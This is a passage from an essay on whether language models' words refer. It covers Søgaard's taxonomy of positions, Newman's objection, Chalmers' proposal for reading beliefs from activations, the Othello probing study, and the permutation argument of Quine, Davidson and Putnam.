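| Inference only | yes | no |
| Structure | yes | yes, because the model's states are organised as the world is |
| Chains of use | yes | yes, because the model's words come from people who referred with them |
| Chatbots only | yes | only after training on human feedback |

He assigns Bender and Koller to the first position but suspects they would accept the second if pressed. Models are too small to memorise most of their training text, yet they handle new inferences well, so they must have learned the inferential relations between sentences. For philosophers who think a word's meaning consists in its inferential role, learning these relations is enough to know what words mean, and the second position leaves little out.

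Søgaard supports the third position by pointing out that researchers can align the vector spaces of two languages by their shape alone and obtain a bilingual dictionary without any paired text. He argues that this would be impossible if models had learned only inferential meaning. But a bilingual dictionary is itself a translation manual, and two languages could have similar patterns of inference, and therefore vector spaces of similar shape, even if neither space had any connection to things in the world. Alignment with models trained on images is better evidence, because a camera's pictures depend on what is in front of it. Søgaard claims only "weak" reference here, meaning reference to some representation of the world.

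Arguing from similar structure also faces an objection that the mathematician Max Newman made to Bertrand Russell in 1928. Any collection with enough members can be given any structure if we can choose the relations freely. A model's states for three people would match three coins as well as they match the people, under some relation between the coins. *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023) replies that the objection works only against the claim that some relation exists. If researchers name the relation in advance and find the same one on both sides, the match is informative. The reply seems right, but the researchers then supply the relation from outside the model.

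The fourth position draws on Saul Kripke's account of names. A man is called James because somebody gave him the name and others passed it on, and a model trained on their sentences may become part of the same chain of use. If so, reference depends on the history of the words, and examining the model's activations would not reveal it.

Søgaard rejects the fifth position because it could treat identical models differently. If a model were already so good that training on feedback changed nothing, then under that position only the copy that had the training would refer. He finds this absurd, but many philosophers accept something similar for people. In Hilary Putnam's thought experiment, "water" refers to H₂O when we say it, but to a different liquid when said by our duplicates on a planet where that liquid fills the lakes. Søgaard's own view, a sixth position, is that internal structure fixes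 reference for some words, such as those for colours, while chains of use fix it for others, such as names.

### Reading beliefs from activations

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a research programme for studying these questions experimentally. Researchers would read a system's beliefs, goals and probabilities from its internal workings and record them in a "thought log". For a system playing chess, the log might include the goal of winning and a probability of 0.8 that a certain queen move will achieve it.

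The programme has a precedent in Lewis's later work. In 1974 he imagined working out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means from all the physical facts about him. Chalmers starts instead from a network's weights and activations, along with any relevant facts about its surroundings.

He sees two ideas behind most theories of what a state represents: that a state represents what it carries information about, and that its content depends on how the system uses it. Probes test whether a state carries the information, and interventions test how the system uses it. One of his examples is a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello. Probes could read from its activations whether, for example, a black piece was on square e4. When the researchers changed those activations to represent a white piece there, the network's moves suited the altered board. The network's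 internal state therefore varies with the situation and guides what the network does, as a state with truth conditions should.

Chalmers says it is tricky to determine whether a language model's attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world. If content depends on a system's surroundings, as it does in Putnam's example, a researcher can't read all of it from activations. Chalmers suggests either giving the interpreter the facts about the surroundings or settling for "narrow" content, which depends only on internal states. With narrow content, the log might contain "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". But someone still has to decide which internal state stands for being clear and which for being a liquid.

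### Moving every name along by one

Quine, Davidson and Putnam each used a version of an argument that shows how hard that decision is. Suppose the French fragment is about only three people, and Robert stands in for Claudine, Marie for Robert, and Claudine for Marie. The table compares the ordinary truth theory with a shifted one.

| Expression | Ordinary theory | Shifted theory |
|---|---|---|
| "Claudine" refers to | Claudine | Robert |
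| "Robert" refers to | Robert | Marie |
| "Marie" refers to | Marie | Claudine |
| A name + "dort" is true if and only if what the name refers to | is sleeping | is the stand-in for someone who is sleeping |

Suppose only Claudine is asleep. In the shifted theory, "Claudine dort" is about Robert, who stands in for Claudine. The sentence is true because Claudine is asleep. "Robert dort" is about Marie, who stands in for Robert, and it is false because Robert is awake. The ordinary theory gives the same results, and the two theories also agree in the other seven combinations of who is asleep.

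The shifted theory can be extended to the rest of the language. In it, a sentence with "aime" is true if and only if the person the first referent stands in for loves the person the second referent stands in for. "Not" and "and" need no change, because they work on whole sentences. A sentence meaning "everyone is sleeping" doesn't distinguish the shifted theory from the original. Each person stands in for exactly one other, so everyone is asleep if and only if everyone is the stand-in for somebody asleep.

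The theories therefore assign different referents to every name but make every sentence true in the same circumstances. The shifted theory isn't interpretive, because "is the stand-in for someone who is sleeping" doesn't translate "dort". But an interpreter of a model would still need to find out what makes "is sleeping" the right translation.

We can't use anything inside a language model to choose between the ordinary theory and the shifted theory. Each has one axiom per name and one per verb, so they predict the same pattern when a speaker learns, loses or revises a word. A causal model of the network has a variable N with three values, which the ordinary theory labels Claudine, Robert and Marie, and the shifted theory labels Robert, Marie and Claudine. Whichever labels a researcher uses, copying one name's state into another sentence changes the same numbers and produces the same output.

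The Othello network is a real example, because rotating the board by half a turn leaves the starting position and the rules unchanged. We could therefore read the network's state for a black piece on e4 as its state for one on d5, and all the probes and interventions would still work if we reread every move in the same way. We choose e4 because of how players use the name of the square.

Facts outside the model narrow the choice of interpretation only if we also assume some principle of interpretation. If a camera activated the state for "Claudine" whenever she came into view, we would want to say that the state refers to her. A defender of the shifted theory could answer that a state refers to the stand-in for whoever activates it. In 1984 Lewis replied to Putnam that some interpretations are better candidates than others because they use more natural properties. Sleeping is more natural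 than being the stand-in for someone who is asleep. Many philosophers find this principle plausible, but no measurement of the model could establish it.

Internal measurements can't fix what human speakers refer to either. A complete scan of the brain of Claudine's mother would show a state that becomes active when she hears her daughter's name, and the shifted theory would assign that state to Robert. Her pointing at Claudine wouldn't settle it, since we could interpret pointing at someone as indicating that person's stand-in. Yet hardly anybody concludes that she can't refer to her own daughter, so the same limit on measurement doesn't show that a language model's words fail to refer. She still differs from a model that receives only text, because she can look into the bedroom to check whether "Claudine dort" is true, while the model depends on what someone writes.
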